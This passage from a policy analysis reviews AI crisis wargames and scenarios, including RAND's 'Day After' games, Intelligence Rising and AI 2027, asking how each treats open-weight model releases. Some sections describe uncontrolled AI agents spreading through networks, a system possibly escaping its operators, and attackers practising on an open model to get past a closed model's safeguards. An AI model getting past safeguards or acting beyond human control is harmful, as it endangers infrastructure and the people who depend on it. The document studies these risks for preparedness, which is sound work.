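| Cooperate with allies | Useful | Needed for action on hosting and cloud services abroad | Yes, in general terms |

FlowGPT's developer depends on the state, so a cabinet can demand a lot from it. Even if the rival's publisher cooperated, it could do little more than shut down its own service, warn its users and hold back its next model.

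Suspension is a blunt measure even for a closed model, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models for all customers in June 2026 showed. Suspending FlowGPT also becomes less useful once the rival is released, because criminals can switch to the open-weight model while the hospitals and firms that relied on FlowGPT lose it. A cabinet that cut off access in the first turn might have good reason to restore it in the second.

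An update to FlowGPT would reach every user but might not end the misuse. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The open release may also weaken FlowGPT's safeguards, because if the two models are similar, criminals could practise on the rival until they find an attack that works on FlowGPT.

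A cabinet can ask FlowGPT's developer for its misuse records. Bengio and colleagues note that many large developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. But when attackers can run private copies of a model, investigators may not know which model the attackers used. War on the Rocks reports that after the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker's agents had run on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed.

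The open-weight rival is, however, easier for a government to examine than FlowGPT. The cabinet had to rely on the developer's account of FlowGPT's risks, but its experts could download the rival and test it without anyone's permission. They could also retrain it to find out what a skilled attacker could turn it into. A government with enough hardware and good technical staff might understand the foreign open-weight model better than its own national champion's.

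Acting through hosting sites would be slow and incomplete. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and CFG reports that thousands of variants without safeguards already circulate. After a site deleted the original, it would still have to find the altered copies. Acting through cloud companies would work better if the rival is as large as Kimi K3, because few criminals own the machines to run such a model. A cabinet can require identity checks at data centres in its own country, but criminals can rent computers in another, so the measure depends on allies doing the same.

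Hardening works against either model. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues list measures for each stage:

- before an attack, multi-factor authentication and regular searches for vulnerabilities;
- during it, isolation of infected systems while backups keep essential services running;
- afterwards, restoration from offline copies and better reporting of incidents.

They found little concrete evidence on how effective such measures are against AI-enabled harms. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which government teams tried one of them, using frontier models to scan public government code for previously unknown flaws. Such scanning takes time, so a cabinet that started in the first turn would be better placed in the second.

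Participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reports that in 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called cyber risk a "core business risk". That statement may get a chief executive's attention, but a list of products to patch would be more useful to a hospital's technicians.

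An open release also weakens the case for keeping intelligence about the model secret, because adversaries can download it themselves, though information about victims and defences remains sensitive. If the publisher is based in a rival state, that state's government may be the only one able to influence the next release. That gives cabinets a reason to talk to it, which they could not do if they confined discussions to a small circle of trusted allies.

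### What the order of the turns can test

An advantage of placing the open-weight model second is that the same officials face the same crisis and an equally capable model, so alarm at the capability itself is unlikely to explain any change in the discussion. This partly achieves the controlled comparison that Goldblum and Reddie recommend.

But the organisers changed several things at once. The rival had open weights, it had few safeguards, and it was not the national champion that the cabinet had funded. A foreign closed model with few safeguards might have left the players almost as helpless. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that Washington decides which allies can use the American models most capable in cyber operations. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has limited leverage in the AI value chain.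 Some of the leverage the players lost in the second turn may have existed only because FlowGPT's developer was domestic.

The order also means that players were already in an emergency when they met the open-weight model, and they had no warning before its release. They had just spent a turn discussing how to control a model through its developer, which probably made the rival look like a pure loss of control.

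A cabinet that encountered the open-weight model first might have asked how its own defenders could use it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that cyber defenders and essential service providers need viable alternatives because the US government can restrict access on its own. An open-weight model could be one such alternative, as it was for Hugging Face's own investigators. Shamir and colleagues mention the open-weight model only as a source of misuse.

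No session began with the open-weight model, so the exercises cannot separate the effects of openness and turn order. The organisers could run further sessions with the turns reversed, and others in which the rival is a foreign closed model with equally few safeguards. If they reversed the order in only one of the three countries, a different result might reflect the country instead. Running all three versions in each country would take nine sessions, with officials assigned at random.

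CSIS likewise wanted more of its own cyber games, to isolate the effects of the death toll, the certainty about who was responsible and the strength of the adversary. Nine sessions would take a lot of senior officials' time, but the number is not unrealistic. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 17 games that RAND held in Europe, or with European scenarios, from October 2025 to February 2026.

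## RAND's simulated White House crises

The FlowGPT exercises used the "Day After" format, which RAND has used far more often to simulate crises in Washington. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The crises involve artificial general intelligence (AGI) or steps towards it. AGI has no agreed definition, but it often means an AI that can perform every intellectual task at least as well as a person.

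Four of the scenarios (Viral Uplift, Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots) are useful for thinking about open-weight releases, although the published accounts do not mention open weights. In each, new actors gain a powerful AI capability, or may soon gain one, by some means other than an open-weight release.

### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND was using this method before AI became a concern. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, it had used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems.

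Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the version for AI. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. Each player represents the interests of one office on the committee, but does not have to imitate anyone who has really held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting in four steps:

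1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider courses of action from their fictional staffs, and recommend a response to the president.
3. A second briefing takes the crisis further, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again.
4. The facilitator asks the players how they now judge their first response.

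In some sessions the players also "backcast", working out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. Notetakers record the discussions. RAND's analysts then look for the questions that decisions depended on, and for the capabilities and ready-made plans, or playbooks, that the players wished they had.

Smith and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly through laws passed in advance, given how uncertain its effects are. They expect policy to develop in response to crises.

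RAND writes both turns beforehand, so a group's first recommendation does not shape the second briefing. That makes the sessions tabletop exercises, though RAND often calls them games. All the players advise the same president, and nobody plays an AI company or a foreign government, so the sessions cannot show whether a company would publish its weights or how Beijing would answer an American threat.

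Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios around October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. That works out at about 13 players per run. RAND has held many more since then, but its published figures are hard to add up. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each draw on 26 games, but these may overlap because both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. RAND's page on its *"Day After" AGI Games* lists "hundreds" of simulations without a breakdown.

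| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | How the capability spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | States and other groups race to acquire similar weapons |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China's new cyber system shuts American spies out of its networks, and cyberattacks follow | One rival makes a breakthrough |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls | The agents spread through networks by themselves |
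| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI | Two countries race towards the same capability |

The organisers narrated all of these developments, and no player could choose to publish a model.

### Viral Uplift and the choice between models and people

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, who included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and sets off a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups try to get biological weapons made with similar AI help. RAND's summary does not explain how the groups would obtain the AI, so the spread of the model is only implied.

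The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more effective to restrict AI models or to focus on particular threat actors. They also had to judge whether AI only strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them. The two questions are probably connected. If AI mainly helps people who already know how to make a virus, a government can watch a limited number of laboratories and groups. If it lets beginners make one too, there are too many people to watch, and controlling the model looks like the better option.

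An open-weight release would undermine this reasoning. Restriction matters most when a model is good enough to help beginners, but it is largely impossible once someone has published the model. A government would have to act before publication, or on the computers people use to run it. Pursuing known actors could still work against a state programme or an organised terrorist group, but it would probably miss someone like the microbiologist in Zhang's threat profiles, who works alone and has less than $1,000.

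ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short digest by an outside site, reports that the exercises showed that containing advanced AI is probably infeasible and emphasised the need to focus on both models and actors. RAND's own summary is safer to rely on and claims less. It lists the choice between models and actors as one of the issues on which the players' judgements depended.

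Participants ranked improved biological surveillance and early warning highest among the capabilities. This would also help after an open-weight release, because a system that detects unusual outbreaks works regardless of which model the attacker used or how the attacker got it.

Participants also wanted proliferation monitoring, which would work differently after an open release. Analysts tracking a closed or stolen model look for the few organisations that hold it. If the model were published, they would know its release date and could measure its capabilities, but they could not list everyone with a copy. Monitoring orders for the laboratory materials needed to make a virus from a design might be more useful.

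The remaining issues were the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, and the tension between security and scientific or commercial progress. Deterrence assumes an opponent whom a government can identify and threaten, which describes a state building a weapon much better than an unknown person with a downloaded model. As for progress, a published model might already have thousands of legitimate users in biology by the time the committee met, and much of the burden of any restriction would fall on them.

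### Cyber Surprise and a system that patches everything

A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes six sessions that RAND held in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior officials. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has a system called LING MAO, which automatically analyses, writes and repairs software. As China starts using it, American agencies lose access to one Chinese network after another that they had long been able to enter.

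Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive, because LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive action. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using American access to Chinese networks before that access vanished, and some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". Fear of a lasting shift in the balance of power made the risk of Chinese retaliation seem more acceptable. Yet the players had little reliable information about what LING MAO could do or how close American models were to matching it.

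In this exercise, the players themselves considered targeting a particular actor, a nuclear-armed state. They could never restrict the model, because China had built it and kept it closed.

If China had published LING MAO's weights, some of these pressures would have eased. American agencies would not have needed to steal the model. They could have tested it and used it to repair American networks, though Beijing might still have had a stronger version in reserve. Sabotaging one installation would have achieved little because thousands of copies would have existed elsewhere.

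The pressure to use access before losing it would remain, because the access disappears when China repairs its networks, which it can do with an open or a closed model. Publishing the model might even add to the pressure, because other countries could use it to repair their networks, and American agencies might lose access to those too.

Publication would also make the attacks harder to trace. While LING MAO stays closed, few outsiders could plausibly have carried out attacks of this quality, which supports the case against Beijing. If anyone with enough hardware could run the model, proof that the attackers used it would do little to identify them, and a president who retaliated against China on that evidence could easily be wrong.

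### Robot Insurgency and agents that spread by themselves

Robot Insurgency comes closest to a loss of control following an open release, although nobody in the scenario publishes a model. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. A week later, investigators attribute the attack to autonomous AI agents with unknown goals that have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories.

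Smith and colleagues found that players responded very differently depending on whom they blamed in the first turn. A Chinese attack would be an act of war, and players wanted their response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. A terrorist attack might call for a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. The players saw these options as mutually exclusive, since Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

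They therefore wanted a way to establish the "origin or owner" of AI agents quickly. With a closed model, the developer knows which customer's account ran the agents, so its records may connect the origin to the owner. With an open-weight model, investigators might identify the original developer without learning who ran the copies. An official who confused the developer with the operator could blame the developer's government for someone else's attack.

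Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Stronger defences would help just as much after an open release. Isolating a data centre would be harder to justify, because a published model can run in one that also serves hospitals and banks, and copies elsewhere would keep running.

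In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, with proposals ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. These proposals depend on the agents being enemies with no legitimate owner. After an open release, most copies of the model would lawfully belong to companies, universities and individuals, and the harmful copies would look much the same from outside.

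Players also wanted to be able to capture a model and study it quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies, because the private sector employs most of the experts. If the model's weights were published, there would be no need to capture it. At least some players in each run argued that the country would need its own AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks. An open-weight model could also serve that purpose if defenders had the staff and computers to use it.

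Smith and colleagues' figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One session had a single official among 12 players, while all 11 players in another had government experience. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The need for attribution came up in all four runs despite these differences, which makes it the most solid result. Communication with the public came up in only two runs, where players could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

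### Two Moonshots and the value of being first

The Two Moonshots scenario has the least to do with proliferation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players first learn that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

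The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and then whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to take aggressive steps, even ones that bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

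Players often proposed helping American companies through investment and looser energy regulation. They also identified opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. Sharing this data would carry an additional risk if a company later published its model's weights, because researchers can sometimes recover training material from a model.

An open-weight release matters here mainly because it limits how long a lead can last. If an equivalent model appears online four to seven months after the American breakthrough, as AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities might suggest, rivals can catch up by then unless the company has used the time to build a better model. But a player who expects a release within months has less reason to risk a confrontation over who gets the capability first, and more reason to prepare for many people having it.

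The participants do not appear to have had an estimate of the lag. RAND could add one to the first briefing and see whether participants become more cautious. This would be easy, because the rest of the scenario could stay the same.

### What theft captures of an open release

The Viral Uplift summary leaves open how the groups get their AI. Theft is one obvious possibility, and it would also suit an exercise on cybercrime. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) sets out guiding questions for governments that face AI systems able to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The questions cover diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military, intelligence and work with private companies. Hodgson and colleagues also recommend that governments continue to wargame such scenarios.

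If criminals stole a model from a European company and sold access to it as a service, much of what followed would resemble an open release. The company would lose control of its model, and the thieves' customers would need neither technical skill nor expensive machines, just like people who pay someone to host an altered open-weight model. Much of what a cabinet learned about protecting hospitals and warning the public would apply equally to a published model.

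However, most of the measures in Hodgson and colleagues' list work better against the thieves. Police have a crime to investigate and a group to arrest. Banks can look for payments to the service. Diplomats can press the country that shelters the thieves, and the company has a strong reason to help. If the authorities seize the servers and no other copy exists, the customers lose the model. After an open release, the weights would stay online for other criminals to use even if the authorities closed one criminal service.

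A theft scenario also lacks the publicity of a release. The thieves may work unnoticed for months, so the first task is to detect the theft. When a company publishes its weights, officials, journalists, investors and criminals all find out on the same day. The government has to explain itself in public at once, and market reactions may become part of the crisis. Defenders can also start examining the model immediately.

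Lawful users are also missing. Nobody in the cabinet has to speak for a university that uses the stolen model in its research or a small company that has built a product on it. So players can recommend the harshest available measures against the model without harming anyone with a legitimate interest. After a real release, the same measures would provoke opposition, some of it well founded.

A company that publishes a model may gain customers and influence, may release another the next year, and may have its government's approval. Players would then need to consider incentives and trade as well as crime. If the model is stolen instead, the developer is a victim whose interests mostly match those of the police, and players have no reason to ask whether the model should have been available.

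Theft is therefore a reasonable substitute for open release in exercises about responding to attacks, but a poor one in exercises about whether governments should permit or restrict release. A designer could narrow the difference by having the thieves post the weights online in the second turn. Everyone would then have access at the same time, and arresting the thieves would no longer stop the spread. But many lawful organisations would avoid stolen weights, so the exercise would still underrepresent the benefits of release.

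### The objection that exercises predict nothing

Girven says the aim of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". They are meant to reveal which decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need, and those may be worth having even if the particular crisis never occurs. A sceptic could fairly say that the exercises don't predict what would happen, because RAND invents the crisis, a dozen people discuss it for two hours, and they face no consequences for a bad recommendation.

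This is a good answer for measures that players wanted whatever the cause of the crisis. Working backups help a water company after a Chinese attack, a rogue agent or an ordinary flood. The answer is less convincing for expensive measures that suit only one scenario. A government cannot prepare for everything, so it needs some view of which scenarios are likely when deciding what to pay for.

RAND makes that choice when it selects the scenarios. Smith and colleagues write that they emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large, though it is unclear how the risk might arise. Gifts from Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have all funded work on catastrophic AI risks, helped pay for the research. RAND states that donors do not influence its findings. Still, a list of needs drawn from these exercises reflects which dangers RAND thought worth rehearsing.

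Girven also makes the larger claim that the runs form "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI. The appeal to preparedness does not support this claim, which requires evidence that players in a two-hour session think as officials would in a real emergency. More runs would show whether players keep making the same arguments, but not whether officials in the White House would make them.

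The more practical problem for open weights is that the exercises prepare governments to work with AI companies. Participants in Two Moonshots wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies. Players in Robot Insurgency thought they might need AI companies' help to analyse the agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American distrust of AI, recommends partnerships with developers before a crisis. RAND's report on economic impacts calls for playbooks to manage relations with dominant AI firms, including emergency intervention.

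These plans all assume that Washington can reach the company and that the company still has some control over its model. They would be of limited use against a model that a foreign company had already published. RAND has said that future runs of Robot Insurgency may give players better attribution tools, to see how much these help. RAND could test the playbooks in the same way, by telling players in the second turn that the weights are online and the developer can do nothing more.

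## Games of the race to advanced AI

RAND's players enter a crisis that other people's decisions about AI have already caused. Two other games, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, cover several years of development, so a player could in principle decide whether to publish a model. Researchers at British and American universities developed Intelligence Rising, and the AI Futures Project is the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Both games are mainly about who builds the most advanced AI first, and open release plays little part in either.

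### From free-form play to a board game

Intelligence Rising began in 2017, when Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe the first two years of development, when they held more than 30 events with three to 70 participants each. At first, players could choose almost any role and attempt any action. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator, so the results depended heavily on that person's view of how the world worked. The players' freedom produced many different futures but made it hard to find patterns in them.

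Avin and his co-authors then built a more structured version for eight players in four teams: the United States, China, and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each team divides a limited supply of "talent", meaning AI researchers, between basic research and products. The technologies form a tree in which earlier ones unlock later ones. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. The teams also negotiate and take public or secret actions, and the facilitator tells them how the world has changed.

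*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players of an early version, adds rules for winning. Every team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. A team wins if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together could do what an AGI does. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops either one without enough safety work.

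According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a typical exercise now has four to 12 players, takes about four hours and covers ten to 14 years in two-year rounds. Two of the game's five versions are still free-form, one for large groups and the other for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Modeling Cooperation, which writes the game's software, reports on a fundraising page, *Modeling AI Competition Dynamics for Better Governance*, that about 1,000 people have taken part over five years.

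*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the main finding is that companies generally end up in a race, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. In the games, governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the frontrunner from deploying its technology.

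### What players share and what they hide

Avin and his co-authors wanted the structured game to explore why a team would keep research secret or publish its results and share its capabilities, and how teams react when they suspect a rival of secret research. In the free-form games, players obtained each other's technology through acquisitions, collaborations and espionage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list cybersecurity among the recurring themes, as expected when rivals can steal research.

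Neither the 2019 paper nor the slides contain a rule for releasing a model's weights. The closest equivalent is a sample card for a general language model, which the slides label a "paper". It gives its owner one extra unit of talent, presumably because published research attracts researchers. The available roles have also changed since 2019, and Axios mentions teams playing companies "like OpenAI or DeepSeek". A team playing DeepSeek has an obvious reason to consider open weights, even if no card mentions them.

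In this game, making research "public" lets the other teams see a project but doesn't give them the result. This distinction mattered in an online game that the players later described in detail. The American team first proposed that everyone put safety research, but not capabilities research, in the public domain. Over several rounds, the four teams agreed to stop most work on capabilities. Companies that no player controlled carried on, and Alphabet's player began to worry that one of them would get to AGI first.

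Alphabet then broke the agreement and openly started the last stage of research towards AGI. China responded with cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters, the United States used nuclear weapons, and China ended in the strongest position. Alphabet's player admitted afterwards that he should have worked in secret, but he hadn't understood how secret actions worked. Alphabet's public research warned its rivals and gave them a reason to attack, but it gave them nothing they could use. An open-weight release would have given them a copy of the model, which they would still have had after an attack on the headquarters.

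### One turn with an open release

The following turn is a reconstruction. It uses the dice and victory rules of the early version, but the scores are invented, and the facilitator's ruling on the release is a guess.

1. Tencent has a budget score of 6, and Alphabet is next with 4. Tencent already has a general language model and puts three units of talent into a product based on it. A die succeeds on a 5 or 6. If one success is enough, the chance is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.
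2. The roll succeeds, and the product adds one point to Tencent's budget. Tencent is now three points ahead and will win if the lead lasts a full turn.
3. Each team has two actions in a round and must take at least one of them publicly. Tencent considers using its public action to publish the model's weights.
4. The facilitator rules that the other teams would get the language model without having to research it, but would still have to build their own products.

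If Alphabet has two units of talent to spare, its chance of success on each roll is 5/9, or 56%. If Tencent keeps the model closed, Alphabet needs one round to develop the technology and another to build the product, and has a 31% chance of doing both within two rounds. If Tencent publishes the model, Alphabet can start on the product at once, and its chance of finishing within two rounds rises to 80%.

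| | Before the product | Tencent keeps the model closed | Tencent publishes and Alphabet builds the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's budget | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Alphabet's budget | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tencent's lead | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Tencent might gain some soft power from publishing, if the facilitator agrees that free models win friends and the dice roll succeeds. But it would be giving up a likely victory, so a team in the lead has little reason to publish. Under these rules, release is mostly a way for losing teams to stop someone else from winning. If the United States were winning because it alone had some cyber capability, Tencent could publish a model that gave everyone the same capability. The Americans would gain nothing new, and their lead would shrink.

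The facilitator must also decide what people outside the four teams do with the model. The early rules include an obvious way to represent the harm from open release but not most of the benefit. One sample card is for automated propaganda, and if anyone can now produce it, the facilitator might lower global stability, which brings all the players closer to defeat. A hospital or small company that benefits from the free model has no score, so its gains count only if the facilitator finds a way to include them.

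The two-year rounds are also a problem, because AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A capability could appear in a closed model, spread to everyone through an open one and become ordinary within a single round. A rule that rewards a lead lasting a full round makes sense only if a lead can last two years.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

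*AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose main rival is a Chinese company, DeepCent. As OpenBrain's AI systems take over more of its research, the research speeds up until the systems become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything. The story then splits into an ending in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer.

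In the tabletop exercise linked to the scenario, participants play governments, AI companies and AI systems. It relies more on a game master's judgement than the structured version of Intelligence Rising does. A participant who commented on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a forum discussion of similar games, said the exercise took more than six hours. The participant wanted accurate responses to players' more creative strategies, but felt the game master only had time for quick, improvised decisions. Another commenter hoped the rules would be published.

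This format would let a player representing an AI company announce an open release at any time. But the game master would have to work out on the spot who could run the model, what they would do with it and how soon, with little help from the written scenario. In *AI 2027*, the capability spreads because China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, not through an open release. A critic who searched the text for "open source" found the term once, in a passing reference to activists.

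### Kokotajlo and his critic

A critic who generally supports open source software complained in an online essay that *AI 2027* and two similar scenarios either ignored open models or treated them as a detail. Kokotajlo replied, and the two argued about whether a model that lags behind the frontier can matter.

The critic started from an estimate that open models were about a year behind. Any capability that frightens OpenBrain's staff one year should then be available to anyone the next, often with no safeguards. In the slowdown ending, for example, testers find in February 2028 that a model called Safer-3 can offer plans for "mirror life", an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. On the critic's estimate, the public would have a similar model by February 2029. The critic asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028, when people all over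 the world could run one.

Kokotajlo answered that he expected open-weight models to be too weak to create a pandemic virus on their own through the end of 2027, and he thought few groups wanted to create one. He thought a minor developer might publish a model in 2028 as good as OpenBrain's from February 2027, but by then the leading companies would have an "army of superintelligences" that could find terrorists before they struck and limit the damage if they succeeded. He wrote that during such rapid progress a year is "so long that it means irrelevance". He said more than once that he was not confident about this.

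Later evidence on the size of the lag favours the critic. If AISI's figure of four to seven months also applied to biology, which AISI does not claim, the public would get the equivalent of Safer-3 between June and September 2028. In that ending, superintelligent AI reaches the general public in the middle of 2028, so defenders outside OpenBrain would get it at about the same time as attackers got an unprotected model. With the critic's figure of one year, defenders would have more than six months to prepare.

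But Kokotajlo's argument does not depend on a long initial lag, because he expects the leader's research to accelerate. Suppose open models are six months behind when OpenBrain's research becomes ten times faster, while everyone else continues at the old pace. Six months later, OpenBrain has made 60 months of progress at the old pace. Open developers, who started six months behind, would reach the same point 66 months after the acceleration began, so the lag has grown from six months to five years.

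The same arithmetic limits his argument, because acceleration lengthens the lag only for capabilities that the leader reaches after it begins. Anything OpenBrain's models could do beforehand still appears in open models six months later. If models can help someone make a dangerous virus before they can automate AI research, open models will also gain that ability six months later, and could still be used to kill people however far ahead OpenBrain is by then.

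How capable a model has to be to be dangerous depends on the harm. Kokotajlo said he would be much more worried if someone showed him, say, ten groups that would love to build a dangerous biological virus and lacked only the expertise. This is a fair test, and nobody in the discussion identified such groups. The test works less well for cybercrime, because plenty of criminals want to break into computers for money. Another commenter hinted at this by pointing out that biology is not the only risk. GLM-5.3's cheap Firefox exploits are far less serious than the catastrophes in *AI 2027*, but they show that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be useful to these criminals.

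The leader's advantage protects other people only if somebody uses it to protect them. Kokotajlo imagined superintelligent systems with access to the data and infrastructure of the US intelligence agencies. A government would have to grant that access, and the systems would have to find a small group running a model on private machines. He also thought that in the race ending the leaders would realistically carry out first strikes on terrorist groups and rival companies that posed a real threat, although he expected few or none to pose one. If an open-weight release did create such a threat, it would lead to a major event in the story, either mass surveillance or an attack on another company.

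Kokotajlo's defence against misuse is weaker still in the slowdown ending, because it requires superintelligence to arrive soon. OpenBrain delays its most powerful systems to make them safer, but open developers need not wait. The critic argued that misuse could become more likely, because the world would spend longer without the superintelligent "policeman" that is supposed to stop it. A policy meant to keep superintelligence under control could therefore leave people more exposed to weaker models.

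Much therefore depends on how fast AI research would accelerate. The critic asked for surveys or formal arguments to support the claim that a year's lag would mean irrelevance. Kokotajlo referred to his own project's research and said he would not trust a survey, since hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question. He is probably right that an open model six months behind would not win a race like the one in *AI 2027*. But the critic was mostly concerned with what people could do with that model during the race, and Kokotajlo's argument leaves much of that concern unanswered.

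### Why release seems unimportant in a race game

In a game with four teams, an open-weight release adds no players, so the facilitator has to imagine what the thousands of people who download the model do. A team that receives a free model still rolls the same number of dice in the next round, because the release does not supply the resource that decides the race. That resource is talent in Intelligence Rising and largely computing power in *AI 2027*.

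This may be a realistic picture of a race to superintelligence, but it leaves out ways in which open models could change the race. One commenter in Kokotajlo's discussion argued that if people knew someone had designed a pandemic virus with an open model, the public reaction would have a huge effect on the course of AI. Civilian uses might suffer while governments continued their work in secret. In a game, an attack by people whom no player represents could change what the players can do.

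Scarcity may not last either. Another commenter pointed to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. After the first developers learned how to make them, others copied the method within months. About $4,500 of further training made one small open model competitive at high-school mathematics, although it remained poor at nearly everything else. If the next important method is as cheap to add to published weights, a company's stock of processors will matter less than it does in these games.

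Designers can give open release a larger role. *No Man's Land*, a game by the investment firm Lux Capital about American AI companies, politicians and defence contractors, lists open source among the trade-offs its eight players must balance.

Avin and his co-authors acknowledge that they focused on powerful actors and say role-plays could be adapted to other points of view. Kokotajlo said that space in *AI 2027* was very limited and that attacks on minor rivals had not seemed worth including. He encouraged the critic to write an alternative version of about three pages.

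The software for Intelligence Rising may soon make it easier to model open-weight releases more fully. Modeling Cooperation plans to let facilitators create new teams in the middle of a game. When a player publishes a model, the facilitator could add a criminal group and a network of hospitals, each with a copy of the model and some talent of its own. Six-month rounds would then give the original four teams a chance to act before the next open model caught up.

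## Written scenarios, and what Beijing did

Race games can represent only a few of the thousands of people who download an open-weight model. A scenario writer can describe as many of them as the story needs, and can write several versions of the same year under different assumptions. The British government has published two sets of scenarios like this, and both include access to AI models among the things that may vary. A narrower set by the newsletter ChinaTalk covers what happens when a Chinese company builds a model that could do serious damage. Some of its assumptions can be checked against events in China in the second half of 2026.

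### Openness as one uncertainty among several

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers, developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) starts from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each has two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. GO-Science discarded the incoherent ones, and experts then chose five of the remaining 13 by vote.

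At the controlled end of the access axis, large technology companies own most models and people use them through the companies' services. At the open end, start-ups and open-source developers play a larger part, and more people run models on their own machines. GO-Science scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on every axis. Two score 5 for access and the other three score 1.

Unpredictable Advanced AI is the scenario that depends on open release. Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced processors in 2025, and only the large companies can afford what is left. Open-source developers therefore work on systems that need less computing power. In the late 2020s they combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks on their own, and release them with few safety measures. The large companies did not expect the method to work and need a few weeks to catch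 up.

Hostile groups have followed the developers closely and use the new tools immediately. They attack infrastructure and public services, and by 2030 intelligence agencies know of terrorists who are using the tools to develop biological weapons. Academics use the same tools to discover vaccines and new energy storage materials, while volunteers fix bugs.

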